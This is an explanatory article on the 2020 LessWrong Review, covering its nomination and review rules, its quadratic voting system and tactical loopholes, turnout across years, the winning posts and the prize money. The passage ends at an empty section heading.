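# The 2020 LessWrong Review: results, winners and changes to the process

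## What the LessWrong Review is, and how 2020's posts reached the ballot

LessWrong is a discussion forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its users write long posts about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. The organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a smaller forum for research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend). Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and these votes count towards the writer's score, called karma. Many users go by usernames.

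Each year, LessWrong's users revisit an earlier year's posts, review them and vote on which mattered most. According to LessWrong's index of the Review, the third round, covering posts written in 2020, opened on 2 December 2021. The results came out on 2 February 2022 and the prizes were announced on 20 February. LessWrong describes the exercise as "kind of like our site's peer review process", though unlike journal referees, its reviewers assess posts after publication, when the posts are between one and two years old.

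Habryka, who leads Lightcone, opened the previous round with *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), which set out the aims of giving authors better feedback and rewards, curating a collection of each year's best posts, and creating shared knowledge of what the community thinks of them. Habryka argued that ordinary votes serve these aims badly because they follow the news and fade. They also don't distinguish posts that readers agree are true and important from posts that float an exciting guess. Waiting a year is a compromise, since the excitement has passed but people can still remember whether an idea changed anything they did.

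Some users saw a small example of this in December 2021, when the site showed them a list of the 2020 posts they had voted for. A few found that they had strongly upvoted posts they didn't remember reading. One thought they had misjudged the posts at the time, since a post can seem valuable on first reading even if the reader never uses anything from it.

Habryka also hoped that the Review would reduce "research debt", meaning good ideas that nobody has yet explained well. Commenters doubted that a round of polishing could do that, and there was little evidence from the first round that it could. At least three people had substantially rewritten their posts because of the Review, and two of them worked for LessWrong.

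### From 3,000 posts to 121

The 2020 Review had three phases. During preliminary voting, in the first half of December, anyone who had registered before 2020 could vote on any of that year's posts except their own, and one positive vote was enough to nominate a post. In the discussion phase, users reviewed the nominated posts. Only posts with at least one review went on to the final vote. *2020 Review: The Discussion Phase* (Vaniver, 2021) scheduled discussion to end on 11 January and voting on 25 January, but the schedule slipped. On 28 January, *2020 Review: Final Voting* (Raemon, 2022) announced the last week of voting. Raemon is the username of Ray Arnold, who organised the round.

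The process began with about 3,000 posts. Vaniver counted 402 with at least one positive vote when discussion began. Raemon (2022) reported in *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* that 400 posts were nominated and 121 were reviewed. Roughly one post in eight was therefore nominated, and three in ten of those received a review.

The difference between 402 and 400 is probably trivial. Raemon may have rounded, or a couple of authors may have withdrawn posts, as Vaniver had invited them to do.

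The other mismatch involved a post missing from the results. A user remembered that the final voting page had listed 121 posts at first and 122 later, and went looking for the missing one. It was Vaniver's own "Circling as Cousin to Rationality", an essay on a group conversation practice. It had a review, dated 13 January, but Vaniver had published it at 2:16 a.m. on 1 January 2020, Central European Time, when it was still 31 December 2019 in California. Raemon suspected that different parts of the site's code had used different time zones and so assigned the post to different years. The fuller results included it at rank 105, so the omission didn't affect the top of the rankings.

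### A preliminary vote in place of written nominations

In the 2019 round, users nominated a post by writing a comment in its favour, and a post needed two such comments to go forward. The comments could be brief. Habryka offered as a model one by evhub, who wrote that a set of questions and answers on the researcher Paul Christiano's agenda was the first thing to make the whole agenda clear, and a major reason evhub later worked on it.

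Raemon dropped written nominations for 2020, partly because of the number of posts. The first round had about 1,500 to sift, and by 2020 the yearly number had doubled. Written nominations also led to repetition. Two people would write that a post was good for the obvious reasons, and weeks later someone else had to write a review saying it was still good for the same reasons.

Users could now score a post with a click, giving it 1 for good, 4 for quite important or 9 for crucial, or a negative score if it seemed misleading, harmful or unimportant. The site then published the preliminary tallies, which were meant to help reviewers decide where to focus. Posts near the top deserved closer scrutiny. Anyone who thought a post had ranked too low could write a review defending it, and reviewers could ignore posts that everyone found middling.

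Raemon worried that the merger had a drawback. One person who looked over the new pages found a "review" more intimidating to write than a nomination, and thought it had been nice for authors to hear from readers who still liked their work a year later. Raemon posted a few short reviews in the style of the old nominations to get things started, and asked whether others felt the same.

The voting page then began to list first the posts that had a review and that the user had not yet voted on, so that even a two-line review would bring a post more voters. Later Raemon added a way to sort for neglected posts, meaning those the user had upvoted that had at least 4 points from users with 1,000 karma or more and still had no review. The front page began to show eligible voters the latest reviews. Some users liked the new arrangement, including a returning reviewer who found it much easier than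 in earlier years because the list worked like an inbox that one could clear. It didn't help another user, who rarely votes and so had a nearly empty list of past upvotes.

It is hard to tell from the totals whether the worry was justified. From 2020 onward, a short note of thanks and a long critique both count as a review, so the number of reviewed posts can't show whether people who would once have written a nomination wrote nothing instead.

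### One review to reach the final vote

Habryka had already applied the requirement of one review to posts from 2019. It does not seem to have applied in the first round. Pace (2020), in *2018 Review: Voting Results!*, reported that "most" of that round's 75 posts got a review, so some reached the ballot without one.

The rule fitted the way Raemon wanted people to vote. The final voting page showed each post's reviews beside it so that voters would at least skim the arguments before scoring it. The rule also gave reviewers a good deal of power. Nearly 280 nominated posts missed the ballot because nobody reviewed them, which doesn't mean that anyone had judged them poor. An author could not vote for their own post but could put it on the ballot by reviewing it. One user reported reviewing every post of their own that lacked a review, plus one by someone else that they would have been sad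 to lose. They stopped there because the other posts they cared about already had the one review they needed.

### Importance, not fitness for a book

In the two earlier rounds, users officially voted on what should go into a printed book. That gave them something definite to picture, but it was unfair to some kinds of work, since a careful empirical post can be tedious to read and a very long one won't fit in a book. For 2020, Raemon asked voters to judge how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, and left the LessWrong team to decide afterwards how to reward it. A dull but valuable piece of data-gathering might get prize money and only a mention in print. Raemon conceded that this was close to what the team had already been doing, but wanted to make it official.

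At least one reviewer still judged a post by whether it could be printed in a book. The reviewer thought "Luna Lovegood and the Chamber of Secrets", a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, was good enough to win, but argued that it should be disqualified because fan fiction must not appear in a book sold for money. Vaniver replied that the story was worth thinking about whether or not anyone printed it.

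The many Covid-19 posts from 2020 were a more serious test. Many had been urgent when they appeared but were of little use two years later. Vaniver advised reviewing them anyway, and asking how well the author had reasoned with the information available at the time, not what the author would have written with hindsight. One reviewer of an early collection of Covid advice did something like this for the suggestion to cover door handles and other frequently touched surfaces with copper tape. The reviewer judged that the science behind it was solid but that it turned out to be mostly irrelevant to this virus.

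### What reviewers wrote

Vaniver gave several reasons to write a review instead of just voting. Reviewers could tell the author what effect the post had, check whether a speculation had come true, or admit that they had trusted a claim only because others seemed to. Authors could review their own posts, and many did.

The user niplav reviewed their own post "Range and Forecasting Accuracy", which is about how the accuracy of forecasts depends on how far ahead they are made, and described several mistakes in it. Raemon counted this among the best self-reviews, since a retrospective is a good time to fix an otherwise useful post.

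Critics tended to check a post's sources. "Studies on Slack", by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a 1976 experiment on flour beetles. In the essay's version, the experimenters hoped the beetles would evolve to have smaller families, but the beetles evolved to eat one another's young. AllAmericanBreakfast, who won the most prizes of any reviewer that round, read the original study and objected that Alexander made cannibalism sound like the only way the beetles had evolved to limit their numbers. The same review also criticized the essay more broadly. The error matters because the essay uses the experiment as evidence for a general theory.

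Raemon had separately hired Bucky to write in-depth reviews, and Bucky worked on the mathematics of "Kelly Bet On Everything". The post recommends the Kelly criterion as a guide to life in general. The criterion is a gambling formula for the share of one's money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. Bucky's comments helped clarify where the mathematics held.

Another reviewer tested a post's claim that most situations people call prisoner's dilemmas (where each side gains by betraying the other) are really stag hunts (where cooperating pays as long as everyone else does it too). The reviewer took five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma and checked which description fitted each. A reviewer of "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction" checked that post claim by claim, rating the figure of 14,000 warheads as true and the figure for their average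 explosive power as "probably true, possibly misleading". In a much shorter objection to the same post, TurnTrout saw little reason for its author's trust that military planners had thought hard about the effects of nuclear war on the climate. The author replied with clarifications.

Some posts and reviews were less serious. A photograph of an elephant seal, titled "Elephant seal", got two favourable reviews. One of them gave it a 4, the score for "quite important".

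Vaniver had promised at least $2,000 for helpful reviews, and Lightcone ended up paying $3,600. The money went out as 33 awards, thirty of $100 and three of $200, to 22 people. Vaniver's final tally was:

| Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|
| AllAmericanBreakfast | $600 |
| johnswentworth | $500 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $400 |
| Steven Byrnes | $200 |
| Zvi | $200 |
| 17 others | $100 each |

The top three recipients received about 42% of the prize money. Lightcone staff were ineligible, and Vaniver withdrew one intended prize after learning this. Bucky was also ineligible, having already been paid. Vaniver announced winners in batches while the discussion was still going on, and raised one of Kosoy's awards to $200 after Raemon argued that early signals about what counted as a good review would do more than larger prizes at the end.

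### What spread, and what later rounds kept

The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good they can with limited money and time, adopted the format in the same month. Its review opened on 1 December 2021 and covered everything published there before 2021, more than 4,000 posts. As on LessWrong, a post needed one positive preliminary vote to be nominated and a review to reach the final ballot. The organisers credited LessWrong's team with the idea and much of the code. Unlike LessWrong, they also offered a total of up to $5,000 to authors who updated their old posts during the review, which is directly relevant to Habryka's hope about research debt. They eventually awarded $12,500, including $2,500 to reviewers.

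LessWrong itself has kept most of the 2020 rules. The next round, for posts from 2021, raised the bar for nomination to two positive votes. *The 2024 LessWrong Review* (RobertM, 2025), which opened the round for 2024's posts on 1 December 2025, kept that threshold, the preliminary vote on intellectual importance, and the rule that a post needs one review to reach the final vote. It also still combined nominations and reviews, though a footnote repeats Raemon's doubt about merging them and mentions a plan to perhaps separate them again "next year". Reviewer prizes continued for at least two more rounds. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (Pace, 2024) lists awards of $200, $100 and $50.

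The field of posts narrowed at a similar rate in the 2020, 2023 and 2024 Reviews, going by the 2020 figures and those in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (Raemon, 2025) and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026).

| Posts written in | Posts | Nominated | With a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 3,000 | 400 | 121 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 |

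The last column is not fully comparable across years, because the counts for 2023 and 2024 leave out reviewed posts whose vote total was not positive. Still, about three in ten nominated posts got through in each of the three rounds. Reviewers have covered more posts as the site has grown, but not a larger share of those nominated.

The one-review rule has drawn the sharpest criticism. In the discussion under RobertM's announcement, a user pointed out that it discourages people from being the first to criticise a post, because even a hostile review qualifies a post for the final vote if it had none before. The critic's alternative is to wait until someone else praises the post. The user proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so that it would not count towards the requirement. Someone replied that there was a related problem, since any review also pushes a post onto the front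 page, where its admirers can find it and vote for it, but was not sure that this one needed solving.

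## How the final vote worked and who took part

Many more people were allowed to vote in the 2020 Review, the third round, than in the first. The first vote, on posts from 2018, was open only to users with at least 1,000 karma. Ben Pace, who designed that vote, counted 430 of them in *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020). In the second round, LessWrong replaced the karma requirement with a registration date. The 2020 Review kept that rule for the final vote, with the start of 2020 as the cut-off, but the team gave extra weight to users with 1,000 karma or more. People who joined in 2020 could review that year's posts but couldn't vote on them.

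### What a vote cost

The final voting page had the same seven buttons as the preliminary vote: 1, 4 and 9, the same three numbers with a minus sign, and 0 for no strong opinion. A 9 counted for nine times as much as a 1, but it cost far more than nine times as much. Each voter had 500 points. The first unit of strength on a post cost one point, the second cost two, the third three, and so on, which makes the total cost of a vote of strength n

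(n² + n)/2

Raemon explained in *2020 Review: Final Voting* that votes of 1, 4 and 9 used 1, 10 and 45 points respectively. Negative votes used as many points as positive votes of the same size.

A vote of 1 used 1 point per unit of strength, a vote of 4 used 2.5, and a vote of 9 used 5. With 500 points, a voter could cast eleven votes of 9, using 495 points for a combined strength of 99, or fifty votes of 4, using all 500 for a combined strength of 200. A voter who felt strongly about a few posts could cast strong votes on them, but had less influence overall than someone who spread the points across more posts.

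*Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, where Pace first proposed the system, argued that if every vote costs the same, people will put all their votes on their favourite post. If each extra vote for a post costs more than the last, they will consider whether the next vote would do more good elsewhere. A commenter explained in economic terms that if the nth vote costs about n points, a voter will keep adding votes to a post until another isn't worth the points, so the number of votes measures how much they value the post.

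The same commenter warned that voters may give a post fewer votes than they think it deserves if they expect it to do well, because votes for a post already sure of a place in the book are wasted. This was probably less of a worry in the 2020 Review, because Raemon asked people to judge importance and the team had not yet decided whether to print a book.

### What happened to voters who overspent

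Voters could use more than 500 points. If they did, the site scaled down the points for each of their votes proportionally so that the total was 500. It then reversed the formula that converted vote strength into points to find each vote's new strength.

A voter who gave twenty posts a 9 would use 900 points, 1.8 times the budget of 500. Dividing the 45 points for each vote by 1.8 leaves 25, and solving (n² + n)/2 = 25 gives a strength of about 6.6. The twenty votes would have a total strength of about 132, more than the 99 from eleven full 9s. Exceeding the budget therefore carried no penalty as such, but spread the same 500 points more thinly.

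Raemon described the reduction as proportional, which is true of the costs but only roughly true of the votes. If someone casts ten 9s, forty 4s and fifty 1s, which also costs 900 points, the 9s shrink to 6.6 (73% of their original strength), the 4s to 2.9 and the 1s to 0.67 (67%). The reduction therefore gave heavy overspenders' top posts slightly more weight, relative to their other posts, than the votes they had cast.

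The first round had no such automatic rule. Pace reported that one user had spent 10,000 points, and that the team threw the ballot out because scaling it down to 500 would have turned most of its votes into zeros. The 2020 rule allowed fractional votes, so scaling no longer turned votes into zeros. If someone had given all 122 posts a 9, each vote would have been scaled down to about 2.4, and the ballot would not have affected the ranking.

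### Seven buttons or fine-tuned votes

In the first round, voters sorted posts into five groups, from "No" to "Crucial". The site converted the groups into votes, and voters could then adjust each post's vote one unit at a time. Voters could also fine-tune their votes in the second round. With 500 points, a voter could give a single post a vote as high as 31. One user in the first round used 465 points to give "Realism about Rationality" a −30. The automatic conversion could not have produced a vote that large, so the user must have chosen it. With the 2020 buttons, the lowest vote anyone could give a post was −9.

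People had worried from the start that fine-tuning was too much work. Pace could vote on 75 posts in about 20 minutes, but Raemon needed about two hours and expected most people to find the system too complicated. Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist who uses the site, thought quadratic voting's attractive mathematical properties depend on individuals voting strategically. Quinn also thought that in practice people mostly do this when there are factions, which can coordinate their votes in ways the system doesn't handle well. Quinn later conceded that LessWrong was close to the ideal place to use it, because its voters are engaged and nerdy and there is relatively little factionalism.

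For 2020, Raemon used the buttons for the preliminary vote and then asked users, in *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, whether to bring fine-tuning back. Raemon was mostly happy to keep the system as it was, because the votes seemed to reflect how good people thought each post was, whereas the previous year's had felt more like an arbitrary way of sorting posts. But most of Raemon's own votes were 4s, and Raemon would have liked another step in the middle to save the 9s for massively important posts.

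A few users wanted fine-tuning back. One argued that it becomes more useful as the number of good posts grows, and that people need somewhere to practise new voting systems if those systems are ever to be used in real elections. Another, also mildly in favour, said that if they wouldn't support an unusual voting system on LessWrong, they wouldn't support one anywhere. But someone else had found the old system confusing and thought 1, 4 and 9 were simple.

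Raemon wasn't sure that the buttons were simpler than fine-tuned voting. Fine-tuned voting shows people the complexity at once, but the buttons hide it, since the value of a click depends on how many other votes the person casts. When the question came up, the site didn't even show voters how many points they had used in total. The buttons were probably easier to use rather than simpler, because they were still quadratic voting, with fewer choices and no display of how many points each vote used.

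When the 2020 Review opened, Raemon planned to test how much the choice mattered by rounding each of the previous year's votes to the nearest 1, 4 or 9 and seeing whether the results changed much. Raemon does not seem to have published the comparison. When the next round opened a year later, the organisers still described it as a plan, in the same words.

Judging roughly from the first round's figures, rounding would probably have left most posts near where they were and moved a few that had very strong votes from one or two people. Such votes were rare, with only 0.6% of all votes falling outside the range from −10 to 16. But Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 in a post's total could move it about ten places, and a single vote of −30 is well beyond that.

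### The trouble with a cheap −1

The most specific complaint about the buttons concerned the −1. A user commenting on the final vote pointed out that it took so few points that voters had a reason to give it to every post they hadn't upvoted, instead of raising their 1s to 4s. Marking down nearly all of the 122 posts would use about 122 points and leave three-quarters of the budget for upvotes. If the smallest negative vote were −2, the same tactic would use about 366 points, and at −3 it would require more points than any voter had.

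The tactic saves points only for voters who like many posts. Only the gaps between posts affect the ranking, so a voter can help their favourites by raising them or by lowering everything else. Raising a favourite from 1 to 4 takes 9 points and widens the gap by 3, an average of 3 points per unit. Raising it from 4 to 9 takes 35 points and widens the gap by 5, an average of 7 points per unit. Giving −1 to all the other posts takes one point for each of them and widens the gap by one unit. On a ballot of 122 posts, this takes fewer points per unit than raising the favourites once a voter has 31 favourites at 1, or 16 at 4.

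Even then, the gain is small for a voter who has already used the budget. A voter with fifty posts at 4 who adds a −1 to the other 72 exceeds the budget, and after the votes are scaled down, the gap between the two groups grows from 4 to about 4.6. For a voter with eleven posts at 9, it grows only from 9 to 9.01. Voters with unused points lose nothing by adding the −1s, but most of them could have gained more by raising their favourites first.

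Several users had already had this idea after the first round, when they realised that they should have lowered all their votes by one. One gave the example of a voter who rates five of 50 posts at 10. Rating those five at 9 and the other 45 at −1 has the same effect on the ranking and, by the user's arithmetic, uses 450 points instead of 500. That calculation squares each vote. Under the formula LessWrong used, the total falls only from 275 points to 270. A bug in the first round made the tactic more attractive than it should have been, because the site didn't count the first unit of a negative vote towards the voter's budget. The team corrected the votes of the 18 users who had gone over budget, and a few posts moved by up to three places.

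In the same discussion, someone pointed out that authors can't vote for their own posts but can help them by voting down everyone else's. One suggested remedy was to shift each person's votes to average zero before counting them, which would remove the advantage. But a post could then receive a negative vote from someone who had no complaint about it.

Raemon had noticed the incentive before the final vote and, if starting over, would have offered a single negative button worth −4. Each −4 would use 10 points, so a voter could cast only 50 with the whole budget. Raemon also disliked tactical −1s because an author who receives one can't tell whether the voter meant it as criticism. Someone replied that the incentive was "a feature" if the aim is to find posts that many people mildly agree on rather than posts that divide them, and preferred three extra buttons to a lopsided scale.

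Few people can have used the tactic on a full ballot in 2020. Raemon saw few downvotes during the discussion phase, and since only 2,877 votes were cast in total, at most about 22 of the 211 voters could have voted on every post. Votes of −1 were still allowed after Raemon's proposal. In a comment on *Vote in the LessWrong Review*, which opened the final vote on posts from 2022, a user worried that people who came to the site only for AI, or only for everything else, could give 1 to every post of the kind they liked and −1 to the rest. A commenter on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* suggested that a few people using such tactics might explain why almost every post had a very small number of negative votes, but thought they gained little by it.

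### How many people voted

*Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that 211 users voted, casting about 14 votes each. That figure almost certainly includes all voters, although Raemon published the ranking by users with 1,000 or more karma just below it. In the 2022 round, only 121 of the 333 voters had that much karma, so it would be odd if the 2020 round had drawn 211 such users.

| Posts from | Voters | Votes cast | Votes per voter |
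|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 59 | 1,272 | 22 |
| 2019 | 88 | not given | not given |
| 2020 | 211 | 2,877 | 14 |
| 2021 | 238 | 2,870 | 12 |
| 2022 | 333 | 5,007 | 15 |
| 2023 | 408 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 363 | not given | not given |

The 59 voters in the first round were 14% of those eligible. *2019 Review* (Raemon and Habryka, 2021) reported 88 voters in the second, and Habryka was encouraged by the increase. But nearly all the growth came from people who had not previously been allowed to vote, since 61 of the 88 had at least 1,000 karma, compared with 59 the year before.

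The jump to 211 voters is harder to explain by eligibility, since the rule only moved forward by a year. The buttons probably helped, because people could click a number on a post from the first day of the 2020 Review, and those votes carried over. In the 2019 round they had to go to a voting page in the last two weeks and distribute their points. Raemon counted 175 people who had voted by the time of the question about fine-tuning. Of these, 63 had voted only once and 73 had voted five times or more, so a minority of heavy voters accounts for much of the average of 14 votes.

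Turnout kept rising for three more rounds. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports 238 voters, and the number reached 408 for posts from 2023 before falling to 363 for 2024. The eligibility rule stayed much the same. For posts from 2021 and 2023, the cut-off was the start of the year under review, but the instructions for 2022 gave the start of 2021, perhaps because nobody had updated the line. In the two latest rounds the organisers asked people to vote on at least six posts, and fewer than four in ten voters did (161 of 408, then 135 of 363).

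Votes per person have fallen since 2018, but established users kept voting at about the same rate. In 2022, those with 1,000 or more karma cast about 23 votes each, compared with 22 in the first round, although they had more than twice as many posts to choose from. Everyone else averaged about 10. Opening the vote brought in people who had opinions on a handful of posts, and Raemon was content for them to vote on those and leave the rest of their points unspent.

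## Which posts won, and what their authors received

The 2020 Review had different winners among all voters and among established users, but the two rankings were otherwise similar near the top. When the LessWrong team counted everyone's votes, microCOVID.org, the announcement of a calculator for the risk of catching Covid-19, won by a very wide margin. Among users with at least 1,000 karma, the winner was "Draft report on AI timelines", in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates when AI capable of transforming the world might become affordable to train. Alignment Forum users also put Cotra's report first, with a large lead.

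In the comments on *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, Raemon compared the rankings and found only one other difference that affected the top ten. "The ground of optimization" and "Simulacra Levels and their Interactions" swapped tenth and eleventh place depending on whose votes were counted. The other nine posts made the top ten either way.

The table describes ten of the posts that did well. The two first-place posts come first and the others are in alphabetical order.

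| Post | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| microCOVID.org | Catherine Olsson and friends | A calculator for the Covid risk of everyday activities |
| Draft report on AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra | A forecast based on the computing power needed to train advanced AI |
| Alignment By Default | John Wentworth | Whether AI might learn human values without special effort |
| An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI | Evan Hubinger | A comparison of eleven plans |
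| Pain is not the unit of Effort | alkjash | Why suffering is a poor measure of how hard someone is trying |
| Seeing the Smoke | Jacob Falcovich | Why people ignored early signs of the pandemic when others seemed calm |
| Simulacra Levels and their Interactions | Zvi Mowshowitz | How statements drift from describing reality to playing social games |
| The ground of optimization | Alex Flint | A definition of optimisation as a physical process |
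| The Solomonoff Prior is Malign | Mark Xu | How an idealised method of prediction could be open to manipulation |
| When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth | John Wentworth | Why money can't buy much for people who don't know what to buy |

### Whose votes should count

The table of results that Raemon published showed only the votes of users with 1000+ karma, with a link to the full figures. One reader objected that this was unfair, saying they could accept a vote open only to established users, but not one that invited everybody and then ignored most of them. Raemon pointed out that the heading above the table identified whose votes it showed, and the reader admitted to having missed it. Raemon had always intended to look at both counts before awarding prizes.

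The reader also proposed a compromise, which was to choose a fixed weight for established users, such as double, and publish the ranking that resulted. Doubling turns out to be the same as averaging the two totals. Suppose a post's total from all voters is A and its total from users with 1,000 or more karma is K. Everyone else then contributed A − K. Halving their contribution has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the established users' votes, and gives

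K + (A − K)/2 = (A + K)/2

The reader had picked double weight for no special reason and was amused to find that it came out as a plain average.

Raemon had been considering triple weight, which by the same reasoning gives (A + 2K)/3. microCOVID.org won under both weightings, with a very large lead even at triple weight. Its lead over Cotra's report among less established users must therefore have been more than three times the report's lead among established ones.

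So the same post came first under both weights. Cotra's report would come first only if the other users were left out or weighted very lightly. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* explains that in the next round Raemon ranked posts for prizes mainly by the triple-weighted score. This is close to what the reader had asked for.

### Looking for cliffs in the scores

Raemon had wondered for a couple of years whether there was a principled way to decide which posts had "won". In earlier rounds, the team mostly went down the ranking until the book was full, skipping posts that didn't suit print, so the number of winners depended on how long the posts were.

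A colleague suggested looking for "cliffs", or sharp drops in score between one post and the next. Among users with 1,000 or more karma, Raemon saw a group of four posts at the top, then another four, then a less distinct group of six, and perhaps another drop at number 53. Among all voters, microCOVID.org stood alone at the top, followed by a group of four and possibly a looser group of nine. A commenter had used a similar method to grade students, so that nobody missed an A by a quarter of a percentage point.

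The method avoids arbitrary near misses, but someone still has to choose whose votes to count. One count gives four clear winners and the other gives one. Both counts show a possible break after the fourteenth post, although Raemon was unsure about it in the count of all voters.

Raemon used the method again a year later. Two posts scored well above the rest and earned $800 each. Six or seven more formed a second group, below which scores declined gradually, with no clear cutoff. Raemon made an exception for "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty", which was in the top ten but outside the second group.

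### Whether a Covid calculator was intellectual progress

Olsson posted the calculator in August 2020 under the username catherio. *microCOVID.org* (catherio, 2020) explained that one microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The post was very short and linked to the calculator, a white paper on how the estimates worked, and a spreadsheet for people who wanted to change the assumptions or track their risk over time.

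People could use the unit to budget their risk. Olsson's group house allowed itself 3,000 microCOVIDs a year for activities outside the house, or about 58 a week, and its members knew of another house that limited itself to four a week. In the comments, Austin Chen estimated that a restaurant meal was about 5,000 microCOVIDs indoors and 300 outdoors. At those rates, one indoor meal would have exceeded the group house's budget for the year, and ten outdoor meals would have used it up.

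Budgeting works because adding up small risks gives almost the exact total. A hundred outings at 100 microCOVIDs each add up to 10,000 microCOVIDs, or a 1% chance of infection, while the exact figure is 0.995%. Adding is less reliable for crowds. Richard Bartlett asked whether an event with 50,000 people was really ten times as risky as one with 5,000, since nobody shares air with all of them. Olsson replied that this was why the calculator had users enter how many people would typically be near them at any one time.

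Several commenters wanted to convert microCOVIDs into money, since people have a better feel for prices than for tiny probabilities. Chen, who was 25 and would have paid between $1,000 and $10,000 to avoid the illness, calculated a price of about one cent per microCOVID. Mowshowitz objected that anyone who valued avoiding Covid at only $10,000 should stop taking precautions altogether, and that the price left out the harm to other people. Olsson also said it left out that harm, but added that nobody yet knew how to calculate it properly.

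When the post came up for review, several people asked whether this was the kind of work the Review was supposed to reward. They agreed that the calculator was useful, but doubted that it was intellectual progress or that anyone would need it in later years. It was also unclear what printing it in a book would mean. LessWrong's moderators had shared some of this concern in 2020, when they generally kept Covid posts off the front page because they would become outdated, but they made an exception for this one.

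When announcing the prizes, Raemon answered that the project's announcement would look odd in a book, but the white paper was a lasting piece of work. Raemon had also taken two general lessons from the project. One was that people can break risk into units that add up. The other was to separate the risk posed by a person, meaning how likely they are to be infected, from the risk posed by an activity.

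The first of these lessons wasn't new. Vaniver already knew about micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death, and thought the calculator's main innovation was combining data on how infectious different activities were with case counts that kept updating. That is a real contribution, though closer to good engineering than to a new idea. In a review, Vaniver called the calculator probably the most visibly useful thing that rationalists (the community around LessWrong) did about the pandemic in 2020.

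The editors of the printed collection later argued, more convincingly, that the calculator had solved a coordination problem. Before it existed, housemates who differed in how cautious they were had to negotiate each visit to friends. Many got tired of this and stopped trying to see anyone. With an agreed risk budget, housemates could do what they liked as long as they stayed within it, and some houses let people exceed it if they paid the others $1 per microCOVID. This argument doesn't depend on the calculator's numbers staying current, and it explains why so many voters who had lived through 2020 valued the calculator highly.

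Wired also wrote about the group house behind the project, and IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science* presented the project as an alternative to classifying activities as either safe or dangerous.

### Prizes and donations

Lightcone put $10,000 into a prize pool for the leading posts' authors. Before dividing it, the moderators compared the rankings from all users, users with 1,000 or more karma, Alignment Forum users and the triple-weighted count. They awarded top prizes of $1,000, which went to several authors, and honourable mentions of $500. Raemon had considered giving extra money to both first-place posts, but no prize exceeded $1,000.

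Readers funded a second pool. In *2020 Review: Final Voting*, Raemon had promised a donation button beside each top-rated post so that people could pay its author directly. The buttons appeared with the results, but the money went into a shared "Unit of Caring" pool. Donors could say which posts they wanted to support, and the moderators would consider this when dividing the money. Lightcone offered to match up to $5,000 and extended the deadline from 10 to 15 February.

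Only twelve people donated. They gave $1,770, with $1,375 for particular authors and $395 for the moderators to allocate. Lightcone's match doubled the pool to $3,540, but about two-thirds of the matching money on offer went unused.

One member of the Lightcone team gave $450, about a quarter of all donations. This donor deliberately chose posts outside the top 15, which were less likely to win a prize, and looked for ones that had changed the donor's own plans. "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction" received $100 because it had convinced the donor that nuclear risk didn't belong among their top ten concerns. An article on indoor lighting that had led them to buy a lot of lamps received $50. Another donor gave $100 for Mowshowitz's "Covid-19: My Current Model", but said the money was for all of Mowshowitz's Covid posts.

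Donations like these could reward work that the vote had missed, but the pool was too small to reward much of it. There were twelve donors, about one for every 18 voters, and the $10,000 allocated according to the vote was nearly three times the amount allocated by donors.

Authors still received far more than in the two earlier rounds, which each offered $2,000 for posts and up to $2,000 for reviews. The two pools for 2020 totalled $13,540, nearly seven times what the previous round had offered for posts. In the first round, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had each received $200 for "Embedded Agents". The team also awarded the 2020 prizes sooner, 18 days after the results. It had got sidetracked after the 2019 round and awarded those prizes about a year late.

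### Pace's case for underrated posts

Before the final vote, Ben Pace argued in *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review* (2021) for 15 posts that had scored too low in the preliminary vote to seem likely to win. Pace set the cutoff by going down the new ranking until the posts matched the length of the previous year's books, which had 59 posts and about 187,000 words. The top 43 posts reached that length, so they were over a third longer on average than the posts in those books.

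Three of the picks were about Covid. Pace praised "A Significant Portion of COVID-19 Transmission is Presymptomatic" for making a point in mid-March 2020 that later seemed obvious. After reading it, Pace stopped asking whether people had symptoms and started asking what risks they had taken over the past week or two. "Crisis and opportunity during coronavirus" had seemed merely "cute" when it appeared. Pace had since come to believe that making a vaccine would have been possible, at least for friends and neighbours, and now regretted not having acted on the post.

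Another three came from Mowshowitz's long series on "mazes", organisations whose members succeed by playing internal politics rather than doing the organisation's work. The series had 17 posts and 46,000 words, which would have filled nearly a quarter of a book. Pace estimated that the three picks plus "Motive Ambiguity", a related essay that was already popular, offered about half the value in some 6,200 words. Pace didn't find the series coherent as a whole and couldn't follow the argument about perfect competition near the beginning. A commenter had given up at the same point because the series called something "mathematically true" without demonstrating it. Mowshowitz replied that it was true by definition, and that many people who disliked those early posts enjoyed the later ones.

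Pace also chose four posts on the theory of agents, including Demski's "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", the only post Pace had given a 9 in the preliminary vote. Pace had forgotten the central ideas of Garrabrant's "Introduction to Cartesian Frames" when first voting, and raised it to a 9 while writing the case for it. The discussion phase was meant to prompt this kind of reconsideration.

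The remaining picks were more varied. "The Skewed and the Screwed", for example, is about how unequal numbers of men and women affect dating. If everyone is heterosexual and as many people as possible pair up, a split of 55 to 45 leaves 18% of the larger group without a partner.

Four of the 15 appeared in print: "The Road to Mazedom", the posts by Demski and Garrabrant, and Demski's "Radical Probabilism". It's hard to say how much Pace contributed to this, because other people also reviewed and voted on them. "Can crimes be discussed literally?", another of the picks, isn't in the book but is listed among the winners in *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, the file LessWrong uses to sort its online collection.

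### The book and the online collection

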